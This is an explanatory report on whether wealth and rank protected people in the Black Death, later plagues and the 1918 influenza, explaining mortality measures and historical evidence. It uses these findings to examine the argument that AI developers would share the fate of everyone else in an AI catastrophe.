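# Wealth, status and survival in pandemics, famines and wars, and what they imply for AI insiders

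## How is the effect of wealth on survival measured?

Historians, economists and epidemiologists study how death rates in pandemics, famines, wars and similar events differ by wealth and rank. They compare death records for groups such as nobles and peasants, taxpayers and paupers, or residents of expensive and cheap districts.

The effect of wealth on survival bears on a dispute about artificial intelligence, which some of its developers think could cause a disaster as bad as any in history. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as putting the chance that something goes "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. If AI developers could survive a disaster that killed many others, fear for their own lives would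 be a weaker reason for caution.

The shared-fate argument is that AI developers will take care to avoid a catastrophe, even where no law makes them, because they would die in it too. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a belief of this kind as widely held and then disputes it. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) also disputes it. The argument depends on the factual premise that the developers would die. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies may have too little incentive to reduce harms that fall on third parties. A catastrophe that developers expected to survive would be closer to that kind of harm.

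In this report, AI insiders are the founders, executives, major investors and senior employees of companies that build frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Non-extinction AI catastrophes are events that AI causes or makes possible, and that kill a large share of humanity but leave survivors. Extinction is a separate case. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that bunkers, islands and guards have usually served the ultra-wealthy well, but argues that they would be useless against an AI that set out to eliminate everyone.

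### Rates and ratios

A mortality rate is the share of a whole group that dies in a given period or event. *Measures of Risk*, an epidemiology lesson from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives the example of an ordinary year, 2003, when 2,419,921 people died in the United States out of a population of about 290.8 million, or a little over 0.8%. Case fatality is the share of infected people who die. In a hepatitis A outbreak from a restaurant's green onions, 555 people fell ill and three died, a case fatality of 0.5%.

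A group can have a low mortality rate but an ordinary case fatality rate, which is the share of infected people who die. Suppose a disease infects 10% of the rich and 20% of everyone else, and kills 10% of the infected in both groups. Then 1% of the rich die, compared with 2% of everyone else. A study of the whole population will find that the rich died at half the rate of others, but a study of only the infected will find no advantage, because the rich differed only in being less likely to catch the disease.

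*The association between socioeconomic status and pandemic influenza* (Mamelund, Shelley-Egan and Rogeberg, 2021) pooled research on the pandemics of 1918 and 2009, and its results differed by comparison group. Low status was associated with worse outcomes in studies that compared patients with healthy people or severe cases with other infected people. But the few studies that compared deaths or intensive-care cases with hospital admissions found no significant association. Someone who read only those hospital studies might conclude that class doesn't affect influenza outcomes.

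Excess mortality is the number of deaths above the number expected in normal times. Our World in Data's *Excess mortality* calculates it by subtracting expected deaths from reported ones, which also captures indirect deaths from the disruption around an epidemic. The method doesn't require a record of what each person died of, which helps with older events. It also accounts for the fact that rich and poor die at different rates in normal years. Suppose 1% of the rich and 2% of the poor die in a normal year, and a disaster kills a further 3% of each. The total death rates of 4% and 5% would suggest that wealth gave some protection from the disaster, but excess mortality is 3% in both groups.

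Relative risk is one group's mortality rate divided by another's. For studying wealth, the most useful version is the top group's rate divided by the general population's. A relative risk of 1 then means no difference, 0.5 means that the top group dies at half the general rate, and anything above 1 means that it dies at a higher rate. Absolute risk is the probability that a member of the group dies, which equals the general mortality rate multiplied by the relative risk.

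If the top group's relative risk is 0.5, it loses 1% of its members when 2% of the population dies, and 30% when 60% dies. In the milder event, wealth saves one rich person in a hundred, and the remaining risk of death is about what an average American faced in the whole of 2003. In the severe event, wealth saves thirty in a hundred, but the rich still face nearly twice the risk of a round of Russian roulette. A self-interested person would want to know the absolute risk, because the same ratio can describe either a small danger or a terrifying one. The example also assumes that the ratio stays at 0.5 as the disaster grows, but it may not, and it must be 1 if everyone dies.

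Many studies instead report an odds ratio, which divides the odds of dying in one group (deaths over survivors) by the odds in another. *Measures of Risk* gives a made-up example with risks of 5% and 1%, where the relative risk is 5.0 and the odds ratio is 5.2, which is close enough for most purposes. The two measures stay close only while the outcome is uncommon. If 1% of the rich and 2% of the poor die, the relative risk is 0.5 and the odds ratio is 0.49. If 30% of the rich and 60% of the poor die, the relative risk is still 0.5, but the odds ratio is 0.29. A reader who mistook 0.29 for a relative risk would think that wealth had cut the risk of death by more than two-thirds, when it had cut it by half.

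Studies also differ in which groups they compare. If five classes of equal size lose 3%, 2.5%, 2%, 1.5% and 1% of their members, the average loss is 2%, and the top class has a relative risk of 0.5 against the whole population but 0.33 against the bottom class. The pooled odds ratio of 1.4 that Mamelund and colleagues report compares the lowest status with the highest, so the odds ratio for the highest against the lowest is about 0.7. A social gradient, in which mortality falls steadily from the bottom of the social scale to the top, suggests that each extra bit of income or schooling helps a little, whereas a sudden drop at the very top suggests some privilege that only a few people hold.

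### Five routes

Wealth or rank can change a person's risk in five ways. It can keep them away from the danger, give them the good health to withstand it, secure treatment, command supplies, and lead other people to spare them or single them out for harm. The first three matter most in epidemics, and public-health researchers have a standard scheme for them. *Pandemic Influenza Planning in the United States from a Health Disparities Perspective* adapts this scheme from earlier work by Diderichsen and colleagues, and separates the chances of being exposed to the virus, of falling ill after exposure, and of getting timely and effective treatment.

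People's ability to keep away from danger depends largely on their work and housing. *Who is worthy of protection?* reports that during COVID-19, preschool teachers, supermarket clerks and taxi drivers had higher infection rates than lawyers and university lecturers, who could more easily work from home, and that overcrowding made it harder for families to isolate a sick member. In a war, keeping away might mean living far from any target or being able to afford the fare to leave the country.

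According to *How did Sweden Fail the Pandemic?*, survival among people who caught COVID-19 depended heavily on whether they already had a condition such as heart disease, kidney disease or diabetes, and these conditions are more common among people of lower social status. Good health is an advantage that people bring to a disaster without having planned for it, and they cannot buy it in the week the disaster starts.

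By contrast, people can pay for treatment or use connections to get it, if a working treatment exists. *Intersectional inequalities in COVID-19 morbidity and mortality in Sweden* lists two obstacles besides a lack of formal access: vulnerable groups are less likely to seek care when they need it, and providers may delay it when they do.

Supplies matter most where people die mainly of hunger. The economist Amartya Sen uses "entitlement" to mean the food that a person can obtain by growing it, earning it, buying it or receiving it as an allotment. People without an entitlement can starve even when there is plenty of food nearby.

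Exemption and targeting depend on other people's decisions. A conscription board may excuse a student, an evacuation plan may put ministers on the first train, and a revolutionary tribunal may try landowners first. A title that gets someone evacuated one year can get them put on trial the next.

A buffer is anything people get through money or rank that lowers their risk in a catastrophe, such as distance, supplies, care or priority. The effects of buffers multiply. If the rich have half the usual chance of exposure, half the usual chance of infection once exposed and half the usual chance of death once infected, their relative risk of death is one-eighth. Each buffer protects against only some dangers. A country house keeps its owner away from a contagious city but doesn't protect an owner whom the authorities want dead.

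### What goes wrong in the comparison

Rich people tend to be older than poor people, to live in different places and to do different work, and any of these differences can change the risk of death by itself. Epidemiologists call this confounding, and it can cause large errors. In a CDC example, Alaska had 472.2 deaths per 100,000 people in 2002 and Florida had 1,005.7, because Alaskans were younger. To correct for this, statisticians work out the death rate within each age group and then average those rates using the same weights for both states. The adjusted rates were 794.1 for Alaska and 787.8 for Florida. In an epidemic that mainly kills the old, a raw comparison of elderly landowners with young labourers would wrongly suggest that owning land increases the risk of death.

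Researchers can also adjust for too much. Age distorts the comparison, but place, occupation and prior health may be how money protects people, and adjusting for them removes part of the effect under study. Of 14 studies of the 2009 influenza pandemic with data on both medical and social risks, Mamelund and colleagues found that eight still showed an independent effect of status after adjustment for the medical ones. In the other six, low status could still have done harm through poor health. Someone who wants to know whether a given group will survive needs to know its total advantage, including any that comes from better health or a house in the country. Some of that advantage may exist because health affects wealth, though. Illness keeps people out of jobs, so workers are healthier on average than the population around them (the "healthy worker effect"), and illness presumably also keeps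 people from reaching high salaries.

Researchers often know where the dead lived but not what they owned, so they classify people by district. This risks the ecological fallacy, which *A comparison of methods for calculating general practice level socioeconomic deprivation* describes as assuming that an association at group level applies to the individuals in the group. For example, if an epidemic kills mostly live-in servants, who do the household's shopping, the burial register will show a high death rate on the richest streets. The problem is likely to be worse for larger areas. *Area deprivation measures used in Brazil* observes that research there uses municipalities, which have 37,000 people on average and in some cases are entire large cities. *Estimation of the Ecological Fallacy in the Geographical Analysis*, a Slovenian study, checked area indices of deprivation against data on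 individuals and found that none was good at telling affluent people from deprived ones.

This is a reason to prefer individual records, but not to discard other data. In the influenza studies that Mamelund and colleagues pooled, results did not differ detectably between area measures and individual measures.

Survivorship bias can make death rates among old elites look too low, because records keep those who survived and lose those who perished entirely. A family history, for instance, needs descendants to preserve it. Suppose an epidemic strikes ten noble houses with ten members each. It wipes out two houses and kills one person in each of the other eight, so 28 of the 100 nobles die. The eight surviving family histories record eight deaths among 80 people, or 10%. Where clerks recorded every noble death but missed many labourers' deaths, the nobles' death rate would instead look too high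 relative to the labourers'.

Records of survivors can also mislead about the poor. Alfani (2022), in *Epidemics, Inequality, and Poverty in Preindustrial and Early Industrial Times*, argues that very lethal epidemics could reduce poverty either by redistribution toward the poor or by "extermination of the poor". If a village of 100 people has 40 poor, and 20 of them die but nobody else does, the poverty rate falls from 40% to 25%. A historian with only the later tax roll might think that poor villagers had become better off.

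The measured effect also depends on who counts as elite. The influenza studies measured status by income, education, occupation, crowding and damp housing, and one of them, from western Iran, put everyone with a high-school education in its upper group. Results for such a broad group reveal very little about billionaires. In a city of a million, the top tenth by wealth is 100,000 people and the top thousandth is 1,000. If the richest thousand had a relative risk of 0.1 and the other 99,000 had 0.8, the relative risk for the whole top tenth would be 0.79, almost the same as if the richest thousand had no extra advantage. Studying the very rich directly is also difficult because there are so few of them. At a general mortality rate of 2%, a relative risk of 0.5 among 100 people means one death instead of two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

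### Money and political rank

Records of elites often mix money and political rank, which protect people differently. Money buys a passage out, a doctor's time or a sack of grain for as long as somebody will accept it. An official with political rank may receive a ration, an exemption or a place in a shelter by order, without paying for it. Some people have only one of these advantages, such as a rich merchant from a despised minority or a party secretary on a modest salary. A duke usually has both, so data on dukes alone can't show which one helped.

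Money stops protecting people when sellers disappear or no longer want it, while rank stops protecting them when the government behind it falls, and may then become a reason to kill them. AI insiders as a group have a great deal of money and, with some exceptions, no formal authority over soldiers, police or rationing offices. Evidence about rich merchants therefore fits them better than evidence about kings and ministers, though the records of kings are usually more complete.

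## Did rank protect people from plague in 1348 and after?

Plague is a bacterial disease of rodents that fleas can pass to people. Its deadliest epidemic in Europe and the Mediterranean, the Black Death of 1347 to 1352, killed between 35 and 60% of the population, according to *Pandemics and socio-economic status* (Alfani, Bonetti and Fochesato, 2023). Outbreaks recurred until the eighteenth century.

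Chroniclers disagreed about whether the rich escaped. *Lifespans of the European Elite, 800–1800* (Cummins, 2017) cites a monk of Cologne who counted nobles, paupers and priests among the dead. *Black Death Bodies* (DeWitte and Kowaleski, 2017) quotes an English writer who thought that "few, virtually none, of the lords and great men" had died. No medicine cured plague, so money could help mainly by keeping people away from infection, or by improving their food, nursing and general health, which might help them survive it.

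### English death rates in 1348–49

The evidence from England is unusually good because the crown, bishops and lords of manors all recorded deaths. The table gives estimates that DeWitte and Kowaleski collected from earlier historians.

| Group | Share who died | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Higher nobility | 4.5% in 1348, 13% in 1349 | Genealogies and inquiries into estates |
| Tenants-in-chief | 27% | Inquiries into estates |
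| Monks | about 45% | Count of 566 monks in twelve monasteries |
| Parish priests with a benefice | about 45% | Bishops' lists of new appointments |
| Village men overall | about 50% | Death duties and head taxes |
| Landless village men | 56–57% | Head tax on the manors of Glastonbury Abbey |

Tenants-in-chief, who held their land directly from the king, were about 54% as likely to die as village men, but more than one in four of them still died. The higher nobility's losses in the two years add up to about 17%, a third of the villagers' rate.

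When a tenant-in-chief died, royal officials held an inquiry, called an inquisition post mortem, into what land the person had held and who would inherit it. In 1948 the historian J. C. Russell used these inquiries to estimate a death rate, which he took to represent the whole population. Ole Benedictow, a historian of the Black Death, rejects that step because tenants-in-chief differed from other people in both class and age. The class difference is no problem for a study of wealth, but the age difference could be. Tenants-in-chief were older than average, so some would have died in those years anyway, and Russell made no allowance for this. If 3 or 4% would have died without plague, plague itself killed nearer 23% of them than the unadjusted 27%.

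Village tenants make a reasonable comparison group, because most were also adult men who held land. Historians estimate their death rates mainly by dividing the number of heriots (duties a lord collected when a tenant died) in the plague period by the number of tenants liable to pay them. The results vary enormously by place. In County Durham, 21% of the tenants of Monkton died and 78% of those of Jarrow, while on three Hampshire manors the estimate is 100%. Small manors can produce such extremes by chance, but the spread suggests that where villagers lived mattered more than how much land they farmed.

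The figure for landless men is less certain. On Glastonbury's manors every landless male over 12 paid an annual head tax, and historians estimate deaths by subtracting the plague year's total from the previous year's. But a man who moved away or took over a dead neighbour's holding would also have stopped paying, so some of the difference between landless men and tenants may come from men who survived.

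A comfortable life alone did not protect the clergy from plague. Priests with a benefice, a permanent post with an income, lived better than most of their parishioners but died almost as often. Monks had regular meals and solid buildings, but about 45% of them died too. The likely reason is exposure, since priests visited the dying and monks ate, slept and prayed together. Fewer than 18% of bishops died. They had no better medicine than parish priests, but they could do much of their work without going near a sickbed.

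Money without land also seems to have been a weak defence, judging by London's wills. Only fairly prosperous Londoners left wills, and seventeen times as many will-makers as usual died in 1349. If about 3% of people died in a normal year, that implies a death rate of 51%, much the same as in the villages. This estimate is rough, and would be too high if fear led more people to make wills, but it offers no evidence that London's merchants shared the great landowners' advantage. A lord with several estates could move between them, while a merchant's business was in the city.

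### Frailty and the second wave

Skeletons provide evidence that does not depend on who paid taxes. Archaeologists have recovered more than 600 people from London's East Smithfield cemetery, which was opened for victims of the Black Death. Sharon DeWitte and her colleagues compared these skeletons with others from an ordinary cemetery that predated the plague, looking for lesions that malnutrition or illness had left on the bones earlier in life. They found that people with lesions faced a higher risk of dying in the plague, so it did not kill people regardless of their health.

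Poor people were more likely to be malnourished and ill, so frailty is one way poverty could have raised their risk of death. Untreated bubonic plague, the most common form, kills 30 to 60% of those infected, so healthier people could have survived more often. But the link to wealth is indirect, because the burials rarely show who was rich. Lesions are also ambiguous, because bone reacts only after a person has survived an illness for some time. A lesion can therefore indicate toughness as well as weakness. DeWitte's statistical model is meant to allow for this. Cummins cites older research in which nutrition made little difference to whether plague killed people.

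Plague returned to England in 1361–62 and killed fewer people than the first epidemic had. It killed 10 to 30% of the better-off parish clergy, 9 to 18% of tenants on three manors with usable records, and almost 20% of London's will-makers. This time the nobility and the tenants-in-chief died at rates closer to everyone else's. DeWitte and Kowaleski find less evidence of an advantage from wealth than in the first epidemic.

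Nobody knows why the advantage shrank, but one possibility is immunity. Chroniclers called the second epidemic a mortality of children, and DeWitte and Kowaleski suggest that adults who had lived through the first may have acquired some resistance. Lords who had avoided infection in 1349 would have had none in 1361. If that guess is right, their rank had partly just delayed their infection.

### The European nobility

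Cummins studied 115,650 European nobles who were born between 800 and 1800 and died after the age of 20. He took their records from family trees that the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints has digitised. To find years of crisis, he divided the number of deaths in each year by the yearly average for the five years before and the five years after. In the resulting index, 1 means normal mortality and 2 means double.

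The index never exceeded 2 in the thirteenth century. After plague arrived, the index exceeded 2 in 1349, 1361, 1369, 1415, 1513, 1563, 1603 and 1625. All were plague years except 1415, the year of the battle of Agincourt. Cummins concludes that plague usually raised noble mortality to between 1.5 and 2 times its normal level. By comparison, deaths in seventeenth-century London rose to five or six times normal during plagues, and burials in Siena in 1363 to almost thirty times normal.

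These multiples can be converted into approximate death rates. Nobles in England and Wales born before 1400 who reached adulthood died at 48 on average, 28 years after turning 20, so about one in 28, or 3.6%, died each year. A doubling of that rate means about 7% died. If half of all villagers died in the same epidemic, the nobles' risk of dying was 0.14 times the villagers'. Yet 27% of the tenants-in-chief died, which would correspond to a multiple of about 7.5.

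Timing explains much of this gap. Cummins's sample covers all of Europe, and plague reached the south before the north. Suppose 1,000 nobles suffer 36 normal deaths a year and 234 extra deaths from plague. If all the extra deaths fall in 1349, the index for that year is 7.5. If half fall in 1349 and a quarter each in 1348 and 1350, the index for 1349 drops to 3.2, because that year has fewer deaths and the years on either side have more. Uncertain dates spread the recorded deaths further. About a third of the nobles have no exact day of death, and for some the record gives only a range of years.

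An index of 3.2 is still well above what Cummins found, so something else must explain part of the difference. Survivorship bias is a strong candidate. Cummins warns that his plague figures are a lower bound, because families that died out completely were less likely to appear in the family trees. The 27% rate comes from inquiries that officials held soon after each death, whether or not the family survived, so it is a better guide than 7% to how many great landowners died in 1349.

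The family trees are more useful for comparing nobles with one another. Cummins tested whether the deaths of people with higher titles were less likely to fall in a plague summer and found no consistent effect, so a duke seems to have been no safer from plague than a knight. Royalty may have been an exception, since no member of the English royal family died of plague after 1500.

Better general health alone is also unlikely to explain why nobles survived plague. English aristocrats and peasants had similar lifespans in ordinary times despite their different diets, which has long puzzled historians. The nobles' advantage appeared mainly during plagues, which fits better with avoiding infection. Cummins points out that nobles had the resources to leave a city when plague broke out.

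### Dijon, London and Eyam

The best individual records only partly support the view that plague became a disease of the poor from the fifteenth century onwards. *The sex-selective impact of the Black Death and recurring plagues* (Curtis and Roosen, 2017) cites several studies that describe this change.

Dijon's tax registers listed the city's heads of household every year, with the tax they paid and a note if they had died. Galanaud, Galanaud and colleagues (2020), in *Mortality and demographic recovery in early post-black death epidemics*, used them to follow about 2,000 householders through the plague of 1400. The top tenth of taxpayers died at almost the same rate as everyone else, 16.1% against 16.2%. This top group had only 180 people, so the study could have missed a modest advantage, but it should have detected one as large as that of the English tenants-in-chief.

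Householders in the bottom half of the tax scale died more often than those in the top half (19.3% against 13.4%). But low wealth raised the risk only for people who had recently joined the register. Among householders in their first year on it, the poor died 1.7 times as often as the better-off, but after ten years the difference had disappeared. Recent registration did not raise the risk for better-off householders.

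Most of these vulnerable people were probably migrants. Of the householders who first appeared in 1399, 28.7% died the next year. The share was 39.6% among those whose surname was a place name, which hints at a recent move. In ordinary years recent arrivals died less often than established residents, perhaps because they were younger, so they were not a sickly group to begin with. Among poor newcomers, those with no traceable relatives in the city died more often than those with family there. The registers don't record why, but a sick person without relatives would have struggled to find anyone to bring food and water.

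The registers omitted beggars and most of the very poor. The pattern also did not recur in the epidemic of 1438–39, when low taxpayers and new arrivals in Dijon had no clear disadvantage. But that epidemic may have been a different disease, and it followed a famine that might already have killed the weakest.

Galanaud, Galanaud and Giraudoux (2015), in *Historical Epidemics Cartography Generated by Spatial Analysis*, mapped the deaths in Dijon street by street and found that the worst-hit areas in 1400–01 and 1428 were in the richer northern part of the city. They suspect that crowded housing and nearby food stores attracted rats. Alfani and colleagues cite this map as evidence that plague spared rich districts, but it shows the opposite. The map alone could wrongly suggest that wealth was dangerous, because rich householders died at the average rate and poor newcomers at the highest.

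In London, rich districts did fare better. Neil Cummins, Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda studied parish burials during the plagues between 1563 and 1665 and found that outbreaks tended to start in the poorest areas, and that the richer central parishes suffered less as time went on. Part of this improvement may have come from wealthy residents fleeing, which would have reduced the number of burials in their parishes.

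Eyam in Derbyshire offers a cleaner test because its records name both the victims and the survivors. Plague broke out there in September 1665 and lasted 14 months. *Epidemiological analysis of the Eyam plague outbreak of 1665–1666* (Whittles and Didelot, 2016) matched the parish register with hearth tax returns. Only better-off households had to pay the tax. In taxed households 52 of 201 people (26%) died, compared with 205 of 488 (42%) in untaxed households. The taxed group's risk of death was about 0.7 times that of the village as a whole.

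Almost everyone known to have caught plague in Eyam died of it, and according to village tradition only three people recovered. Better-off families must therefore have survived more often mainly by avoiding infection. Whittles and Didelot suggest that they had cleaner houses with fewer rats and fleas, or that they fled. They estimate that the disease passed between two people 56 times faster if they lived in the same household, so one infection could destroy a family.

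### Northern Italy in 1630

At the end of 1629, French and German armies carried plague across the Alps. It killed 30 to 35% of the population of northern Italy, about two million people. Curtis and Roosen report that these last great Italian plagues killed rich and poor alike, unlike those of the previous two centuries. Many city councillors died in office. In the small town of Nonantola, Alfani and Bonetti compared households whose head had a title such as *messere* with all others and found no significant difference in mortality. That comparison used only two broad classes, so it could have missed an advantage for the few richest families.

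Carmagnola, a town of about 7,600 people south of Turin, has much better records, which Alfani and colleagues have studied in detail. On 1 January 1630, four months before plague arrived, the council appointed two health officials, both from the richest families in town. They posted guards at every entrance and turned away travellers from infected places. The precautions failed, possibly because the Duke of Savoy's army was quartered there. One of the officials, Ottavio Maghino, died along with his wife and two servants. By the end of the epidemic the town had lost 1,885 people, or about 24%.

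The town built a temporary isolation hospital, or *lazzaretto*, outside the walls, with wooden huts around a convent. When someone fell ill, officials were supposed to send the whole household there. Healthy people stayed 30 days, and those who recovered from plague stayed another 30 days afterwards. The hospital took in 1,583 people, of whom 28% died. This was a low death rate for the time, partly because many patients were healthy when they arrived. In the hospitals of Florence, Padua and Venice, between half and three-quarters of patients died during various plagues.

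Alfani and colleagues used a tax on income to sort households into classes. The top three classes, together about 18% of households, contained landowners, merchants, public officials and leading artisans. The fifth contained labourers and lesser artisans, and the sixth people too poor to pay any tax.

Rich families seem to have tried to keep out of the hospital. Alfani and colleagues estimated how many people each class should have sent if officials had followed the rule, and compared this with the number who went or had already died at home. In one group of districts, mostly suburbs outside the walls, the expected average was 6.5 people per rich household, but the actual average was 3. For the poorest households there, the expected average was 4.3 and the actual average was 2.5. In the districts that included the walled town, members of rich households also arrived over a longer period,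 with an average of 19 days between the first and last arrivals, compared with 4 days for the poorest households.

This evidence is suggestive but uneven. In the walled town and the districts grouped with it, both rich and poor households accounted for about two-thirds of the expected number. In the other districts, labourers' families arrived slightly further apart than rich families. Larger houses might also have had room to isolate people at home, which could explain some of the missing members without favours from officials.

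Alfani and colleagues' data support a narrower conclusion than their argument that avoiding the hospital backfired on the rich, who entered late and died there more often. Among the 670 patients whose class they could identify, the death rate was 39% in the top three classes, 35% in the fourth, 43% in the labourers' class and 26% in the poorest. After adjusting for age, sex and health on arrival, they found no detectable difference between the rich and the labourers, but among patients who caught plague, the poorest had about twice the labourers' odds of survival. That result comes from a small group, as only 57 of the 670 patients belonged to the poorest class.

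The hospital's poorest patients did relatively well, probably because it gave them free food, clean water and more space than they had at home. But they were not typical of the town's poor. Beggars faced expulsion at the first sign of plague, and many probably died elsewhere. Poor people who lived alone often never reached the hospital, and neighbours or officials found them dead at home. The low death rate inside the hospital therefore cannot show that poverty was an advantage in Carmagnola.

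The rich had more choice than others, but they did not know which option was safer. So many people died in the hospitals of larger cities that avoiding a hospital was sensible. In Carmagnola, doing so seems to have gained them nothing, because the hospital was better than its reputation and a sick person at home might have had nobody to help.

The region's rulers, the court of Savoy, took refuge in Cherasco, a walled town about 25 kilometres from Carmagnola that by local tradition escaped the plague. Diplomats met there in 1631 to settle the war that had brought the armies to Italy. Guards and walls can't fully explain why Cherasco was spared, because Carmagnola had them too, and luck may have played a large part. But a court could wait to see which towns stayed healthy and then move to one, whereas landowners in Carmagnola had to stay where they were unless they left early.

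### Who could flee, and what it achieved

Flight was the best protection against plague that money could buy. It required early warning, somewhere to go, and an income that continued while the owner was away. A landlord could collect rents from a distance, but a weaver who left his loom lost his living. Some wealthy people stayed because they had duties in the town as health officials or councillors. Maghino's duties kept him there, and four members of his household died. Mario Abrate, the historian who first assembled Carmagnola's records, wrote that plague struck the rich and powerful there as blindly as it struck anyone else, but added that these were people who had not fled.

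Governments made flight harder as they learned to fight plague. By 1630 Italian states checked travellers at borders, mountain passes and harbours, and towns demanded health certificates. Once the authorities declared a town infected, other places turned its people away. Carmagnola came under such a ban in early July, about ten weeks after plague appeared, so people who had waited to see how bad it would get were too late to flee. William Mompesson, the rector who led Eyam's villagers in agreeing to quarantine themselves, had his own children sent to safety in Yorkshire.

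Historians cannot easily measure how much flight helped, because local records may not show whether people who left before an outbreak died elsewhere. If a historian counts them as survivors, the rich look well protected. If the historian counts only those who stayed, as in the Carmagnola hospital, the comparison leaves out the people who benefited most from being rich. The finding that rich and poor in a town died at similar rates may therefore be true only of the rich who remained.

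The benefit of fleeing must also have depended on how widely plague spread. In 1348–49 it moved across England at about a kilometre a day, so anyone with a horse could outrun it. But within about a year and a half it had travelled the length of the country, and death rates on rural manors were about as high as among London's will-makers. Moving to the country helped only if plague had not yet arrived there or had already passed. Later English outbreaks seem to have been more regional, which left more safe places to go. This may be one reason London's richer parishes did increasingly well, while an advantage from wealth is hard to find in northern Italy in 1630, when plague covered most of the region.

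Fleeing protected only people who could support themselves when they arrived. Country people who fled the Black Death to Cairo seem to have died there in large numbers, as poor migrants did in Dijon in 1400. A nobleman who left town usually went to a house with servants and stores of food, while a poor family was more likely to end up in a crowded room among strangers.

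## Did the influenza of 1918 kill rich and poor alike?

The influenza of 1918 spread through the air and went around the world in months, so rich people could rarely escape it by moving to another town, as some had done during plagues. *Race and 1918 Influenza Pandemic in the United States* puts the worldwide death toll at 50 to 100 million, or 2.5 to 5% of the world's population.

For much of the twentieth century, most historians believed that the 1918 influenza had killed all classes equally. Mamelund and colleagues note that these historians relied partly on anecdotes, such as the King of Spain falling ill and Prince Erik of Sweden dying at 29.

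It was reasonable to believe that the influenza killed rich and poor alike, because the virus was new and few people had any immunity to it. Ordinary influenza mainly kills the very young and the old, but in 1918 death rates rose most among people aged 20 to 40, and doctors reported that the disease struck the strongest and healthiest. The better health that usually protects the rich therefore seemed useless. There were also no effective vaccines or antiviral drugs for them to buy. Hospital patients do not seem to have survived more often than people whose families nursed them at home (Mamelund 2004, *An egalitarian disease?*).

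Famous patients are weak evidence, though, that the flu killed rich and poor at the same rate. By a common estimate a third of the world's population caught the virus, so some kings were likely to be among them, and a disease that infects every class can still kill some classes more often than others.

### Early surveys

Some evidence against the old belief was available by 1931, when the American epidemiologist Edgar Sydenstricker published a survey of white residents in nine US cities. *Not the great equalizers*, a review of research on the 1918 influenza and COVID-19, gives his figures for illness and case fatality. The mortality rate in the last column is the product of the two.

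| Economic group | Fell ill | Died, among the ill | Died, among the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-to-do | 23.2% | 1.5% | 0.35% |
| Moderate | 26.0% | 1.5% | 0.39% |
| Poor | 33.0% | 1.7% | 0.56% |
| Very poor | 37.3% | 2.8% | 1.04% |

The well-to-do died at a third of the rate of the very poor, but at almost the same rate as people of moderate means. The well-to-do died less often than the poor mainly because they were less likely to fall ill. Among people who fell ill, only the very poor were much more likely to die.

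The old view that the influenza killed rich and poor alike rests mainly on evidence from England. A house-to-house government survey in several English cities in 1920 found no clear link between social status and falling ill or dying. A later study of regions in England and Wales also found no clear effect of social status, but it adjusted for infant mortality and household crowding, which may have removed part of the effect.

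### Two parishes in Kristiania

The Norwegian demographer Svenn-Erik Mamelund was the first to follow individuals of different classes through the pandemic. He studied Frogner, a wealthy parish in the west of Kristiania (now Oslo), and Grønland-Wexels, a poor area in the east. Together they had about 41,000 inhabitants. The city took a census by name every February, so Mamelund could match the death register to the censuses of 1918 and 1919 to see who had survived and who had died. Norway was neutral in the First World War, so the war barely disturbed these records.

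He sorted people by occupation into a bourgeoisie (executives, professors, doctors and senior officials), a white-collar middle class and a blue-collar working class. According to the censuses, Frogner had 1.1 people per room and the east had 2.3, while 57% of residents in Frogner and 1.6% in the east had a bathroom.

Influenza and its complications killed 81 people in Frogner, in the west of Kristiania, and 169 in Grønland-Wexels, in the east, or roughly 0.4% and 0.7% of their residents. *Was Spanish influenza in Kristiania a socially neutral disease?* (2005), an analysis of the two areas, found that people in apartments of four to six rooms died half as often as people in one-room apartments. It also found that mortality was 50% higher in the eastern area. The middle class and bourgeoisie had 19 to 25% lower mortality than the working class, but this difference was not statistically significant.

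Class still mattered, because people with better jobs could afford bigger apartments in better districts. In Mamelund's first analysis, which adjusted only for age, sex and marital status, the bourgeoisie died at 0.66 times the working-class rate and the middle class at 0.70 times. Those figures are a better estimate of the total advantage of belonging to a higher class. The bourgeoisie had almost no advantage over the middle class, even though a senior official earned about twice as much as a clerk.

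The richest parish, Frogner, had a smaller advantage over the city as a whole. After adjustment for age and sex, its mortality from influenza and pneumonia was 25% below the city average. At the other extreme, mortality in the parish of Wexels was 59% above average.

Mamelund found no significant difference between classes within Frogner. About a fifth of its residents were domestic servants, who had low incomes but often lived in their employers' large homes. They may have shared some of the protection those homes gave, but 81 deaths are too few to tell.

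### When the gradient reversed

Bergen, on Norway's west coast, has an unusual record of who fell ill in each wave. Nurses interviewed every household in eight randomly chosen districts, which had 10,633 inhabitants. Mamelund (2018), in *1918 pandemic morbidity*, used the results to compare illness by apartment size.

| Rooms | Ill in summer 1918 | Ill in autumn 1918 | Ill in winter 1919 | Ill in any wave |
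|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 15.2% | 11.2% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 31.3% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 48.1% |
| 3 | 20.4% | 17.8% | 11.9% | 42.8% |
| 4 or more | 20.2% | 19.6% | 10.3% | 42.9% |

People in small apartments were much more likely to fall ill in summer, but people in the largest apartments had the highest rate of illness in autumn. By the end of the pandemic, the overall rates differed by only a few percentage points.

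Better-off families probably avoided the summer wave by chance, because many were on holiday outside the city when it arrived in July. Workers in transport, hotels and industry stayed, met more people and went home to more crowded rooms. But infection in summer gave many of them immunity, so by autumn the rich were more likely to be still susceptible.

This explanation is incomplete, because Mamelund's autumn percentages already exclude most people who had been ill in summer. Among the rest, people in large apartments still fell ill more often. Some residents of small apartments may have become immune through summer infections too mild to notice, which the survey would have missed. People in small apartments would also have had fewer people to catch the virus from, since many of their relatives and neighbours were immune.

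The reversal is less certain than the summer gap, because it was significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than researchers normally use. The survey also recorded only 72 deaths, too few to compare death rates between apartments.

Other data suggest that people infected later were more likely to die. According to *Not the great equalizers*, surveys in the United States and Norway found a case fatality rate of about 1% in summer and 2% in autumn. If those rates applied equally to everyone in Bergen, the first two waves would have killed 5.0 in every 1,000 people in one-room apartments and 5.2 in every 1,000 in the largest ones, so the rich would have gained nothing from missing the first wave. English lords may have had the same problem in the plague of 1361.

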